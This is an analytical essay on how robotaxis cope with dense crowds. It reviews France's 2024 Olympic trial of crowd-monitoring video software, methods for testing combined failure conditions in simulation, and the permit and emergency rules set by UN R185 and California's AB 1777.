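With half a metre of clearance all round, a round robot 0.7 metres across needs 2.3 square metres of free space and a car needs 18. If people stood at random, a spot at CrowdNav's density would be free for the robot 73% of the time and for the car 8% of the time. At one person per square metre, those chances fall to 10% and about one in 66 million. People do not stand at random, and they leave space around a car, but the car needs that cooperation in crowds where a small robot can still find gaps by itself.

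Success rates from robot trials are a poor guide to how a robotaxi would perform in a dense crowd. A car that misjudges a gap can run over someone's foot, while a robot may bruise a shin. The robot can often turn on the spot, but a car needs room ahead or behind to turn, and the crowd fills that space.

Cars do have some advantages. They are easy to notice, and at a walking pace of one metre a second they can brake to a stop in less than ten centimetres. A car can therefore creep forward without a reliable forecast of the next five seconds. Each small movement prompts the people in front to step aside, and the car can wait until they do, much as human drivers do outside a stadium.

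That works only if people are willing and able to make room. Some want the vehicle to stay where it is. In a packed crowd, even willing people cannot step aside because others are in the way. Joint forecasting and creeping may both help at one or two people per square metre, where people still have some freedom to move. At four or more, neither can open a gap, and a car already inside has to wait for the crowd to thin.

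Meanwhile the stationary car narrows the street for everyone else. By Weidmann's curve, a street 12 metres wide between buildings can carry at most about 14.7 people a second in one direction. A robotaxi two metres wide stopped in the middle reduces that to about 12.2. If 14 people a second are leaving a show, the street could carry them all without the car, but with it there, the crowd behind it grows by more than 100 people a minute.

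## Automated crowd monitoring at the Paris Olympics

A city or robotaxi company could use cameras that estimate crowd density to detect that a street is filling up before a car gets stuck in it. France tested such cameras around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Unlike robotaxis, which crowds disrupt, this software is meant to work in crowds, so their presence can't excuse its mistakes. An official committee also observed the system in use and published its findings, which nobody seems to have done for a robotaxi fleet at a large event.

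The committee, chaired by Christian Vigouroux, reported its findings in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025). It was only partly independent, because its members included the police and transport operators who were using the software, alongside members of parliament and experts in data protection, technology and civil liberties. The police and operators also supplied nearly all the figures.

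### What the law allowed

A law of 19 May 2023 let police, fire services and the security staff of the national railway (SNCF) and the Paris metro operator (RATP) run software on live surveillance video. They could use it only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, so a political march did not qualify.

A decree listed eight things the software could flag: excessive crowd density, crowd movement, someone going the wrong way, someone in a forbidden zone, an abandoned object, a weapon, a fire, and a person on the ground after a fall. The law banned facial recognition and all other biometric identification. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about anyone.

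Before an event, technicians drew a detection zone on each camera's picture and set a threshold, such as a number of people per square metre. When the software classified something as crossing the threshold, it sent an alert with the camera, time and type of event to a trained officer or security agent, who looked at the video and decided whether anyone needed to go there. The software did not mark the part of the picture that had triggered the alert. RATP would have liked such a marker, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without one.

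The trial covered about 800 cameras in some 70 places between April and December 2024, and cost just under €900,000. Wintics supplied software to the Paris police, SNCF and RATP. Its rival Videtics supplied only the city of Cannes, which first used the software at its film festival.

### Correct alerts and useful ones

The table gives the main results that the Comité d'évaluation collected. Each operator decided for itself which alerts counted as useful.

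| Operator and period | Event type | Alerts | False alarms | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | Density | 401 | 42 (10%) | not given by type |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong way | 21 | 0 | not given by type |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 (43%) | not given by type |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | not given by type |
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden zone | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
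| RATP, Olympics | Density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Density | 5 | 0 | not given |

RATP's density alerts were correct 88% of the time, but only one in 346 mattered to its staff. An alert counted as correct if it matched the software's settings, so a maintenance worker in a metro tunnel counted as a correctly detected intruder. Of the 102 objects that SNCF's software correctly flagged as unattended, 81 were cleaning equipment.

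The report also lists more than 80% of SNCF's alerts during the Olympics as correct, which does not fit its other totals. SNCF counted 233 false intrusion alerts across all its events, but only 179 of its intrusion alerts came from outside the Olympics, so at least 54 of the false ones came from the Games. Adding the 168 false object alerts leaves at most 78% correct.

Cannes had the worst start. During the 13 days of the festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts, or about two a minute around the clock, for one police officer per shift. If an officer needs 30 seconds to check an alert, that rate takes up the whole shift. Officers checked 25,639 of the alerts, and none required sending anyone to the scene. For later events, Cannes raised the thresholds and chose lower-mounted cameras, and its officers became much more positive about the software. The software led to only one intervention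 in Cannes, at the Christmas market, when it identified a blunt toy sword from a fairground stall as a weapon.

Accounts conflict on how often the alerts led to action. RATP claims 62 interventions based directly on them. The committee says that RATP's operators passed 62 cases to the security control room and that "a few" led to an intervention. The Paris police said that 55 of their Paralympic alerts allowed the command room to act. Event types other than density produced only 30 alerts in total, so at least 25 of the 55 must have concerned density. But the committee says that no density alert required an intervention, and it counts only one police intervention in the whole trial, for an intruder. The police and committee accounts can both be true if "act" includes something as small as a radio call.

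The committee attributes the low numbers partly to the unusually large number of police, soldiers and volunteers on the ground. Dangerous density tends to build up at event exits and near ticket sales areas, where staff are already standing, and the committee expects they would have reacted without an alert. SNCF did not use the software in stations near the Stade de France because they had so many staff, nor in stations where nobody could have reached the scene in time. The software was more useful at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, where police used it to watch a large, empty riverbank with cycle patrols nearby.

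The Games were therefore a poor test of how useful density alerts are. Stewards who can see the crowd do not need them, but a robotaxi dispatcher several miles away might. Similarly, SNCF found that density alerts in its stations had little security benefit but thought they could help to manage the flow of passengers.

### Why crowds are harder to detect than intruders

To detect an intruder, the software has to find one human shape in a zone that is normally empty. Perspective causes most of the mistakes. In the flat image, a person standing safely on a platform can appear to have their head and chest over the track. Shadows, reflections, branches in the wind and passengers stepping off a train also set off false alarms. Technicians can remove many of these by redrawing the zone.

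Density is hard to measure because people in a crowd block one another from the camera's view. The police had mounted some cameras so high that the software struggled to separate tightly packed people. Cameras too close to the crowd also did badly, because they showed only parts of bodies. Someone also has to watch each place beforehand to decide what density is abnormal there.

Operators often set the threshold high to spare their staff frequent alerts. One setting triggered an alert only when more than ten people stood at a density above five per square metre, and the committee says such thresholds explain why Cannes had no density alerts during its festival. The crowd in Pamplona began to move as a mass at about four people per square metre. Suppose a station hall of 200 square metres gains five people a second. Its density would rise from two people per square metre to four in 80 seconds,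 and to five in another 40. An alert at five would therefore come 40 seconds after the hall had reached the Pamplona level. An alert at two would give 80 seconds' notice, but an ordinary rush hour might trigger it every day.

Crowd movement is harder still to detect, because it has no clear definition. The software sometimes flagged people who were simply walking the same way at a normal pace. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it had no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF and the police recorded two each, for a reported total of five. The committee says in one passage that performance on crowd movement was broadly satisfactory and in the next that the results remain uncertain. The government's Olympic delegation described it as "demonstrated", but five alerts are too few to support that.

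A crowd also makes the software worse at its other tasks. People can block the camera's view of someone who has entered a forbidden zone. The software recognises an abandoned bag well when the floor around it is empty, which is rare in a busy station, but may miss it when a stranger stands next to it. It also mistook seated people, including homeless people, for luggage.

Weather and darkness added to the errors. Technicians had adjusted the system in fine weather, and when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games, operators had to switch off some cameras for a time. At the Gare du Nord, SNCF's software mistook puddles for abandoned objects. Infrared let the software work at night, when most intrusions on the tracks happen, but it worked much less well then. Fire detection confused flames with car headlights, emergency beacons, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset.

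Police cameras put up for a single event sent their video over 4G, and a slow connection can deliver too few frames per second for the software to work. Around the Stade de France, where the 4G network was saturated, the police used optical fibre instead.

Short events left little time to fix mistakes. During the Nice-Cannes marathon, the software had the permitted direction of travel reversed, and the supplier corrected it only after the race. At a music awards ceremony, poor coordination with the organisers led to badly placed detection zones. Cannes now wants organisers to say earlier where barriers and tents will stand.

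### The events that nobody counted

False alarms are easy to count because each one lands in front of an operator. A missed event leaves no trace unless somebody else notices it. Engineers use two measures:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

where *TP* is the number of correct alerts, *FP* the false alarms and *FN* the missed events. The trial measured precision. It produced almost no evidence on recall, which matters more in a crush. Raising a threshold usually improves precision and worsens recall, so SNCF's perfect score on five density alerts may only mean that the software stayed silent unless the case was obvious.

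To find events the software missed, people have to watch the video and compare what they see with what the software detected. The committee asked several times for such checks on a sample, but operators made them only occasionally, citing a lack of time and staff. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the police did check after the committee asked, and the software had detected the only two police patrols that entered the forbidden zone that day.

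Watching a random sample of the video can help estimate how many intrusions the software missed, but not how many dangerous surges. RATP ran the software on 300 video streams for 20 days, which makes 96,000 hours of video if we assume 16 hours a day. A random 1% would take 960 hours to watch. It would include about 12 of the 1,222 intrusions the software correctly flagged, and a similar share of any it missed. But if ten dangerous surges had occurred, the sample would have less than a 10% chance of including even one. No crush was reported during the Games, so there may have been no dangerous surges.

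The committee wanted staff to stage events by dropping bags and walking into forbidden zones, to test whether the software detected them. RATP considered testing crowd movement with its own employees in a closed station, but did not go ahead because it was unsure that the law allowed it. That test could not have safely reproduced a dangerous crowd density.

SNCF examined one real incident, at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024. None of the cameras set up to measure density there had a view that would have allowed the software to detect overcrowding. An accuracy score would not count this as an error, but anyone relying on the software would have had no warning. A fair measure of missed events would have to include those outside the cameras' view.

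### The crush at the Kumbh Mela

Early on 29 January 2025, a crush at the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage in Prayagraj, India, killed at least 30 people, by the authorities' initial count. Police were using cameras with AI software to estimate the crowd's size and density. They said people had broken through barriers and trampled pilgrims waiting by the river to bathe.

Indian media reported afterwards on a video in which a senior administrator warned sleeping pilgrims over a loudspeaker that more people were coming and there could be a stampede, and urged them to get up and bathe. The authorities do not seem to have published the software's alerts from that night, so it is unclear whether it gave a warning or whether anyone acted on one. Without those records, the deaths do not show that the counting failed, because clearing a riverbank at night takes much longer than recognising that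 it is too full.

### The civil-liberties dispute

Before the Games, La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, told the committee that the Games were a "pretext" for introducing a technology that would later expand, perhaps to facial recognition. It also argued that data on a person's silhouette could count as biometric. The Human Rights League (LDH) said the same of gait, and feared that cameras would replace staff on the ground.

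The Olympic delegation replied that the trial had shown the technology to be compatible with civil liberties. The delegation also said it supported keeping humans in control and not using facial recognition for this purpose. The committee found no breach of the constitution, European law or the trial's own rules. It accepted that detecting a silhouette is lawful, but noted that this is contested. It criticised the public notices as too small and unclear. Only 32 people viewed SNCF's web page about the trial during the Olympics.

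Users' wishes support the prediction that the system's use will expand. The delegation wants to extend it to everyday security. Police operators suggested using it when a protest march suddenly changes direction, one RATP agent wanted it to find unlicensed street vendors, and SNCF operators wanted automatic searches for people in real time. The law prohibited all of these uses during the trial, despite the demand for them. The public may not object much. In a survey for the committee, 81% favoured cameras that use AI to spot risky situations and 76% favoured cameras that recognise individuals, although 62% thought that AI would make general surveillance commonplace.

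Another objection, raised by the human-rights commission CNCDH in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), is that the people who judge a computer's alerts may end up carrying out its instructions. RATP's staff did not do this during the Olympics, since they passed on only 14 of 2,085 alerts. The opposite danger seems greater in a control room like that, because someone who has rightly dismissed two thousand alerts may also dismiss the one that matters.

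The trial's original authorisation ended on 31 March 2025. Shortly before then, the French Sénat found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and leaned towards extending the trial. A report from the Assemblée nationale also found it too early to judge and favoured continuing. Another Assemblée report, on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games, considers using the system at those Games.

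In summer 2026, the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of a new security law known as RIPOST. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the law's main measures, so the technique is now part of a general security law as well as the legislation for the Games.

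## Testing for conditions that arrive together

The Paris trial produced almost no evidence about how the software handles a crush, partly because no crush happened. Robotaxi mileage has the same weakness. A fleet can drive for years without encountering fog, a failed network and a packed street on the same evening, and a car stuck in a crowd for four hours adds nothing to its mileage.

Engineers often treat failures as independent events with a constant rate λ per mile. The chance of driving *m* miles without one is then

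$$e^{-\lambda m},$$

which falls to 5% at about 3/λ miles. A clean record of that length rules out any higher failure rate with 95% confidence. For fatal crashes, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives 275 million miles by this method, which the research organisation RAND used, and 69 million in an example that also counts evidence from before the road tests. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gets 844 million by choosing a stricter target and doubling the distance for safety. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites more than 11 billion for a trial that would have an 80% chance of demonstrating safety. The figures differ so much because they answer different questions, but they all treat one mile as being as informative as any other.

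It makes more sense to count events. Waymo's eight large events without a known breakdown left room for a breakdown rate of up to 0.31. For 30 clean events, the limit comes from

$$(1-p)^{30}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095.$$

Thirty events without a breakdown are still consistent with a breakdown rate as high as about one in ten. Lowering that limit to one in 100 would take 299 events without a breakdown, or about 30 years in a city with ten such events a year.

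Even this assumes that the events are independent, and six matches at one stadium are not. They share the same exits, phone masts and traffic plan. If *n* events fall into groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between outcomes within a group, they are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. Thirty events at five venues, six at each, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth fewer than nine. The limit on *p* goes back up to about 0.3, hardly better than for Waymo's eight. Old successes also lose value whenever the company changes its software or enlarges its fleet.

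### From a recorded scene to a test

Scenario-based testing puts a vehicle through chosen situations instead of having it drive a large number of miles. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the German research project PEGASUS developed such a method because proving safety by distance driven was impractical. Engineers describe a situation in words, such as "people leaving a show walk in front of the car", then give each quantity a range, such as a crowd density of 0.2 to 3 people per square metre. They then pick exact values from these ranges and run the test.

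Many tests start from recorded drives. A simulator can replay the other road users exactly as they moved, but if the car under test brakes earlier than the recorded car did, a replayed pedestrian may walk through it. Simulated people therefore have to react to the car, and engineers have to model those reactions. On a closed course, engineers use real cars with dummies or volunteers, which tests the sensors and brakes properly but allows far fewer runs.

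Recordings are also short of difficult moments. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that in a widely used Waymo dataset, the recording car never moves in 20.44% of the recorded slices, and 30.39% of the opening frames have no other road user within ten metres. Choosing routes at random does not help much either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* points out that random routes are unlikely to cover even roundabouts well, and roundabouts are much more common than fireworks crowds.

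### How testing in pairs misses a dead car

Suppose a developer picks five conditions for a fireworks night: a crowd on the road, an unplanned street closure, low battery charge, a slow network and a surge in help requests. If each can be present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations.

In a hypothetical case, a crowd holds up a car for two hours and a road closure holds it up for two more. The car has 12% of its 85 kWh battery left and draws 3 kW while standing, so it can last three hours and 24 minutes. It would get through either delay alone, and with a well-charged battery it would get through both, so it runs out of power in the road only when the crowd, the closure and the low charge occur together.

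Testing one condition at a time takes six runs, including one with everything normal, and the car passes them all. Six better-chosen runs can cover every pair of conditions:

| Run | Crowd | Closure | Low charge | Slow network | Help surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | bad | bad | – | bad | – |
| 3 | bad | – | bad | bad | bad |
| 4 | bad | – | bad | – | bad |
| 5 | – | bad | bad | bad | – |
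| 6 | – | bad | – | – | bad |

Every pair of bad conditions occurs together in at least one of the six runs. The car still passes every run because no run combines the crowd, the closure and the low charge. The table leaves out four of the ten possible combinations of three conditions, including this one.

Ten runs are enough to include every triple. In five of them exactly one condition is bad, and in the other five exactly one is normal. A single run with every condition bad would also have revealed the dead car, but the engineers would not have learned from it which conditions mattered.

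The number of runs needed grows quickly when conditions have more than two settings. With five settings for each of the five conditions, covering all pairs takes at least 25 runs and covering all triples takes at least 125, out of 3,125 combinations. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes algorithms that look for small sets of runs covering every interaction among a chosen number of parameters, but someone still has to choose that number. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a score for how complete a set of simulated tests is, based on coverage of single categories and pairs. For these five conditions, the table above would get the maximum score.

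After choosing the ranges, engineers often draw exact values at random according to how common they are in the real world. If they draw each condition separately, the bad ones will almost never coincide. The remedy is to learn the joint distribution from data. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked practitioners about the research, reports that they considered this highly relevant but difficult, because the correlations are complex and it is unclear how much coverage is enough. Data from ordinary evenings would not contain the fireworks correlations, so someone has to write those in by hand.

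In *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2024), France's transport ministry suggests another shortcut. If the manufacturer shows that the car handles the most severe scenarios in each family, an assessor can presume that it handles the milder ones. This works for braking distances but is less safe for crowds, because a car that refuses to enter a street with four people per square metre may enter one with 1.5 and be trapped when more arrive. The ministry lists crowds near stadiums, groups with flags or banners that block the view, and broken traffic lights as separate entries. It warns that passing a fixed list does not prove safety, since no list can be shown to be complete.

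Robotaxis on the same street also interact with one another. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that tests with one automated car miss critical behaviour that emerges among several. For example, a simulation with a single Waymo could not have produced the row of Waymos that blocked Edie Road. The paper's search method, EVITA, triggered a greater variety of interactions among automated cars than earlier methods did.

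### A fireworks night, worked through

A fuller test might simulate 100 robotaxis around a fireworks show from 7 pm to 1 am. All the settings here are hypothetical.

| Condition | Mild | Bad | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd on the road (people per square metre) | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mobile network | normal | 10-second delays | no link for 30 minutes |
| Street closures | all on the map | one unmapped | two unmapped, including a main exit |
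| Charge on arrival | 60% | 30% | 12% |
| Agents busy with other cities, out of 70 | 10 | 40 | 65 |

Testers should let the simulation generate the cars' requests for help instead of setting them in advance, because a stuck car repeats its request and each late answer adds to the queue, as in the San Francisco blackout. The simulation should also slow the network as the crowd gathers and drain the batteries while the cars wait.

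The table gives 243 combinations. If the engineers run each one 20 times with different simulated pedestrians, they need 4,860 runs, or 29,160 simulated hours. Five hundred computers working at real-time speed would finish in about two and a half days, so with this few conditions the engineers don't need to limit their tests to pairs.

The engineers should then simulate every evening a second time, with human-driven cars in place of the robotaxis. If the simulated human drivers are realistic, comparing the two runs will show how much of a jam the robotaxis caused. Nobody could make this comparison for the real Fourth of July, because the evening couldn't be rerun without them.

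| What to measure | Pass mark in this example |
|---|---|
| Longest time a stopped robotaxi blocks a lane | 5 minutes |
| Time until the last robotaxi leaves or parks legally | at most 10 minutes longer than for human drivers |
| Extra delay to an ambulance crossing the district | 1 minute |
| Cars that a crew must retrieve | 2 |

The pass marks should apply to each run, not the average. If 19 runs don't delay the ambulance and the twentieth delays it by 40 minutes, the average delay is two minutes, which sounds tolerable. A real ambulance arrived 40 minutes late in the blackout. The company should also set the marks before it sees any results, preferably with the fire service, or it will be tempted to choose whatever its cars achieved.

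After twenty clean runs of one combination, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. After the first sweep, the engineers could run each of the ten combinations that came closest to failing 299 times. If all those runs are clean, the upper limit on each combination's failure rate falls to 1%, at least in the simulator.

The company can also use the pattern of failures to decide what to change. If nearly all of them involve cars that arrived with 12% charge, setting a minimum charge will help more than improving pedestrian forecasts. If they mostly occur where two closures are missing from the map, the company needs a faster way to learn of closures from the police. It can then test the worst few combinations on a closed course, with a dozen cars, slowed modems, movable barriers and volunteers at a density low enough to be safe.

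### Agents, telephones and tow trucks

Much of what went wrong in the recorded cases happened outside the cars. A load test of remote assistance would send simulated requests to real agents during a shift and raise the rate until the wait passed a set limit. Queue arithmetic can roughly predict that rate if each answer takes 30 seconds, but testing with real agents is the only way to find out whether an answer still takes 30 seconds when the video freezes and a police officer on the screen is waving at something out of view.

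Other industries already test their systems by causing failures on purpose. Netflix has for years run software that switches off its own servers at random, so that its engineers notice when a service depends on one of them. A robotaxi company could cut the connection to ten cars, first on a closed course and later on quiet public streets with staff on board, and count how many pulled over and how many stopped in the lane. It should cut the connection at its own servers as well as at the cars' modems, because a test of the modems alone could miss a server fault like the one that observers suspect in Wuhan.

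In a retrieval drill, testers park 20 disabled cars at locations unknown to the crews, ideally in evening traffic, and time how long the crews take to clear them. The hotline needs a test with many callers at once, because one call on a weekday morning would reveal little about how it performs on an evening like the one when city staff made 31 calls.

Training for emergency crews is much better documented than exercises of this kind. When Waymo (2024) announced an independent safety confirmation of its training programme, it reported that its specialists had trained more than 15,000 first responders from over 75 agencies. With GHSA, an association of American state highway-safety offices, it has made an online course for police, firefighters, ambulance crews and tow-truck operators. A firefighter who knows how to move a Waymo can clear a street without waiting for anyone. But Waymo's hotline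 failed San Francisco's dispatchers only six months after the announcement. Training firefighters could not have shortened the hotline's queue, though a joint exercise would have had a fair chance of exposing the problem.

Published results are hard to find for full exercises involving a fleet, its agents and a city's dispatchers. The clearest results so far came from a real event, the December blackout. Small exercises can also be informative. Police needed only two of their own patrols to check their monitoring software at the Olympic rowing venue.

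### What the standards ask

The most important new rule is United Nations Regulation No. 185 on automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It is not yet in force. According to the UN's formal notice (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member parties object within six months of 30 July. The United States does not belong to the underlying 1958 agreement, so the regulation will not bind robotaxis in San Francisco.

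Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes R185's main testing requirements. A manufacturer must explain how it chose its scenarios and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it uses to judge that they reasonably cover the car's operational design domain. The manufacturer sets these targets itself. Foretellix sells software for measuring this coverage, so it has an interest in making the requirements sound strict. At a UN session in March, reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

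The regulation sorts situations into nominal, critical and failure. According to Foretellix's summary, a critical situation requires prompt action to avoid a crash, and a failure involves a fault that compromises the driving system, such as a broken sensor. Forty robotaxis waiting in a crowd with every sensor working fit neither description, so the Fourth of July jam might count as nominal. The regulation's separate requirement on unreasonable disruption of traffic would be the natural place to address such a jam.

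Remote help is a bigger gap. The drafting group lists remote assistance and connectivity among the matters the first version does not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, which means switching a system off from a distance (GlobalAutoRegs, *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*). In October, Britain suggested that the next version might set requirements for how a car should perform when expected remote support does not arrive (GlobalAutoRegs). Such a requirement would have applied to the cars at San Francisco's dark junctions.

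Draft guidance from the spring says that a manufacturer can judge coverage by the environment, the car's abilities, the type of scenario and the traffic rules, together with "their interdependencies". An assessor could cite that phrase when asking about crowds and slow networks together, but guidance creates no new duties.

Older standards address this problem less directly. ISO 34502 sets out a framework for scenario-based safety tests, but it applies only to limited-access highways and leaves out traffic-flow efficiency, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems scenario based safety evaluation*. It therefore doesn't cover a row of robotaxis holding up traffic on a city street. The related ISO 34505 covers how to judge test cases by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity (BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems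 scenario evaluation*). A fireworks night is infrequent but complex, so its priority depends on the weight given to each criterion.

UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Philip Koopman led, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. It does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks, so how well a safety case covers conditions that arrive together depends on how rigorously the assessor questions it.

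European approval looks for common-cause failures inside the vehicle. Claytex's *AVS #6* gives the example of a damaged power cable that disables several sensors at once. A crowd that fills the road and congests the phone network is also a common cause, but it is outside the vehicle.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo reviews a release against twelve criteria before approving it. One criterion, "Impeded Progress", covers improper stops and cars that need retrieval. Waymo compares the predicted rates of these events with targets, taking account of delays to other vehicles and the planned size of the fleet. Favarò and colleagues give no target values, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure.

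Its example of such a rate is duration divided by exposure, which can stay low over a year despite one very bad evening. The 1,593 stops in the blackout lasted at least 53 hours combined. Spread over a year of driving by 3,000 cars, each on the road ten hours a day, that is about 17 seconds per 1,000 hours. A target for the worst evening would reveal such a failure. Favarò and colleagues also assign "Impeded Progress" to the car's behaviour alone, and put remote and roadside assistance in a separate operational layer. The blackout was a failure of the two in combination, though Waymo may well examine them together, since the broader system-safety review covers both.

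### Generating rare scenes

Since recordings contain so few dangerous moments, many researchers now generate them. They usually take an ordinary recorded scene and change how one other road user behaves until the test car fails. Wu and colleagues' model, AdvScene, changes the opening scene instead. It first learns from ordinary traffic what a realistic scene looks like, then learns by trial and error in simulated drives which opening scenes tend to become dangerous. It also requires the test car to be going somewhere, so it cannot produce scenes in which that car is parked.

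*RCG* (2025) uses real crashes to keep the invented behaviour believable, and reports scenarios that are more plausible and more effective for training and testing. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) studies "world models", AI systems that predict how a driving scene will continue after each action the car might take. Human drivers and safety operators prevent most accidents while recording the training data, so the data rarely show how a dangerous moment ends, and the models fail systematically in such situations. The study trains a model meant to predict safe and dangerous outcomes without favouring either, then tests how well the model guides a car's choices on real sensor data from staged pedestrian crossings.

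All this work is about finding collisions and near misses. A robotaxi stopped in a crowd is not about to hit anyone, so a generator that rewards danger would miss it. AdvScene's training can use any score a simulator can calculate, so in principle a researcher could replace the danger score with minutes of lane blockage or ambulance delay.

### When the simulated crowd is too polite

Simulated people behave as their designers expect. If the designers assume that pedestrians step aside for a car, the simulated car gets through, and even 300 successful runs don't show that real pedestrians would move. In the trials by Shen and colleagues, every planner did worse as simulated people cooperated less. Crowd models learned from data have biases of their own. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that generators steered towards danger may keep producing a narrow subset of rare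 cases, and that the field still lacks standard ways to measure their coverage and realism.

The simplest response is to make the doubtful assumption one of the test conditions. The engineers can run the fireworks night with 90% of people making room, then 50%, then none. If the fleet passes every time, the assumption hardly matters. If it passes only at 90%, they need to measure how many people make room at the next festival.

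They can also test the simulator on the blackout of 20 December. Given that night's 829 cars and dark signals, it should produce close to 1,593 stops and 60 retrievals. If it produces 200 stops, it is missing something important. Matching the blackout after weeks of adjustment proves little, so a fairer test is to adjust the simulator on the blackout and then use it to predict events on the Fourth of July. Only Waymo has the logs needed to do this.

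Staged trials show how real people react, but the volunteers know they are in a trial, and nobody can safely ask them to stand six to a square metre. The densest crowds will therefore remain the least tested part of any simulation.

Much of the fireworks test does not depend on how pedestrians behave. A company can directly measure how long a battery lasts, how many requests 70 agents can answer and how soon a tow truck arrives. In the blackout, the queue and the hotline caused much of the trouble without a festival crowd in the street. A failure in simulation is also easier to trust than a pass, because engineers can check whether it is real by trying to recreate it on a closed course.

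## Rules for when a fleet may run and when it must stop

A robotaxi company can test its fleet thoroughly and still ignore the results, unless its permission to operate depends on them. Engineers call a point where a system must meet stated evidence requirements before it may operate or expand a release gate. A fleet can face one when the company applies for a permit, before a planned event, and during an emergency, when someone must decide whether the cars may keep running. In California, different people make each of these decisions.

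| Gate | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit or expansion | State motor-vehicle department; the utilities commission separately licenses paid rides | Safety case, test miles, past failures | Weeks or months |
| Planned event | The city proposes limits and the company agrees to them | Crowd forecast, planned closures | Days or weeks ahead |
| Emergency | Police, fire crews or dispatchers for one area; the company for its whole fleet | Reports from the street, the company's own data | Minutes |

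### What a permit requires

The permit rules changed on 28 April 2026. Until then, the motor-vehicle department could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. After Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet because it could not order one.

Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must test for 50,000 miles on public roads, throughout the operational design domain it applies for, before it can carry paying passengers. An expansion requires 25,000 miles. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish the initial 50,000 miles in 50 days and might never meet a large crowd. By the earlier calculation for records without failures, 50,000 miles without a failure would rule out only failure rates higher than about one in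 17,000 miles.

The safety case could be a stronger test. The company must describe its evidence on part failures, dangers that arise when nothing has failed, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. It must also explain how it rehearses its response to incidents, and give the average and longest communication delays between a car and its remote agents. A simulated fireworks night would fit well in the safety case, but the rules do not require one.

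The California DMV receives a description of the evidence, which it may show to outside experts. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous" and that no single standard covers these systems.

For crowds and disasters, the biggest gap in the rules is that a company can triple its fleet without applying again. It must reapply before it enters a new area, uses a new type of road, changes its hours or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. The safety case may mention an expected fleet size, but exceeding it does not trigger a new review. Companies that are still testing must tell local authorities how many cars they will use, but the notice for a commercial service covers roads, days and hours, not the number of cars. The extra permit requirements that Cummings and Koopman proposed for large fleets would fill this gap.

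Waymo's permit also has no expiry date, so the company faces this gate again only when it wants to change something on the list.

### Thirty seconds to answer the telephone

California's emergency duties come from AB 1777, a 2024 state law that the new regulations implement. Its main section took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*. Companies must answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the situation of the cars on the road and be able to stop a car, move it, or let an official move it. The time limit applies only to answering the call, so a car may stay in the way for much longer.

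Meeting the limit should be cheap. During the blackout, San Francisco's 31 calls took 156 minutes in total over five hours, which would have kept one person busy about half the time. If calls of that length had arrived at random, three people with no other duties could have answered all but one or two in 100 immediately. A company might need more people in a real emergency, when calls cluster and other cities may be calling too, but one with 3,000 cars can afford them.

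If a car has an override that lets someone on the scene move it, police and firefighters must have access to that override. If Lurie is right that overrides failed on the Fourth of July, Waymo may have broken this rule three days after it took effect, although no override can move a car with a flat battery. Even when an override works, emergency crews still have to move the car. Gioino reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency department, said in March that these crews were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis.

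### What must happen within two minutes

AB 1777 also lets an emergency official, including a dispatcher, send a company an emergency geofencing message. The message gives the area to avoid, by address, junction or coordinates, and how long the cars must stay away. The company then has two minutes to act, but sources differ on what it must do in that time.

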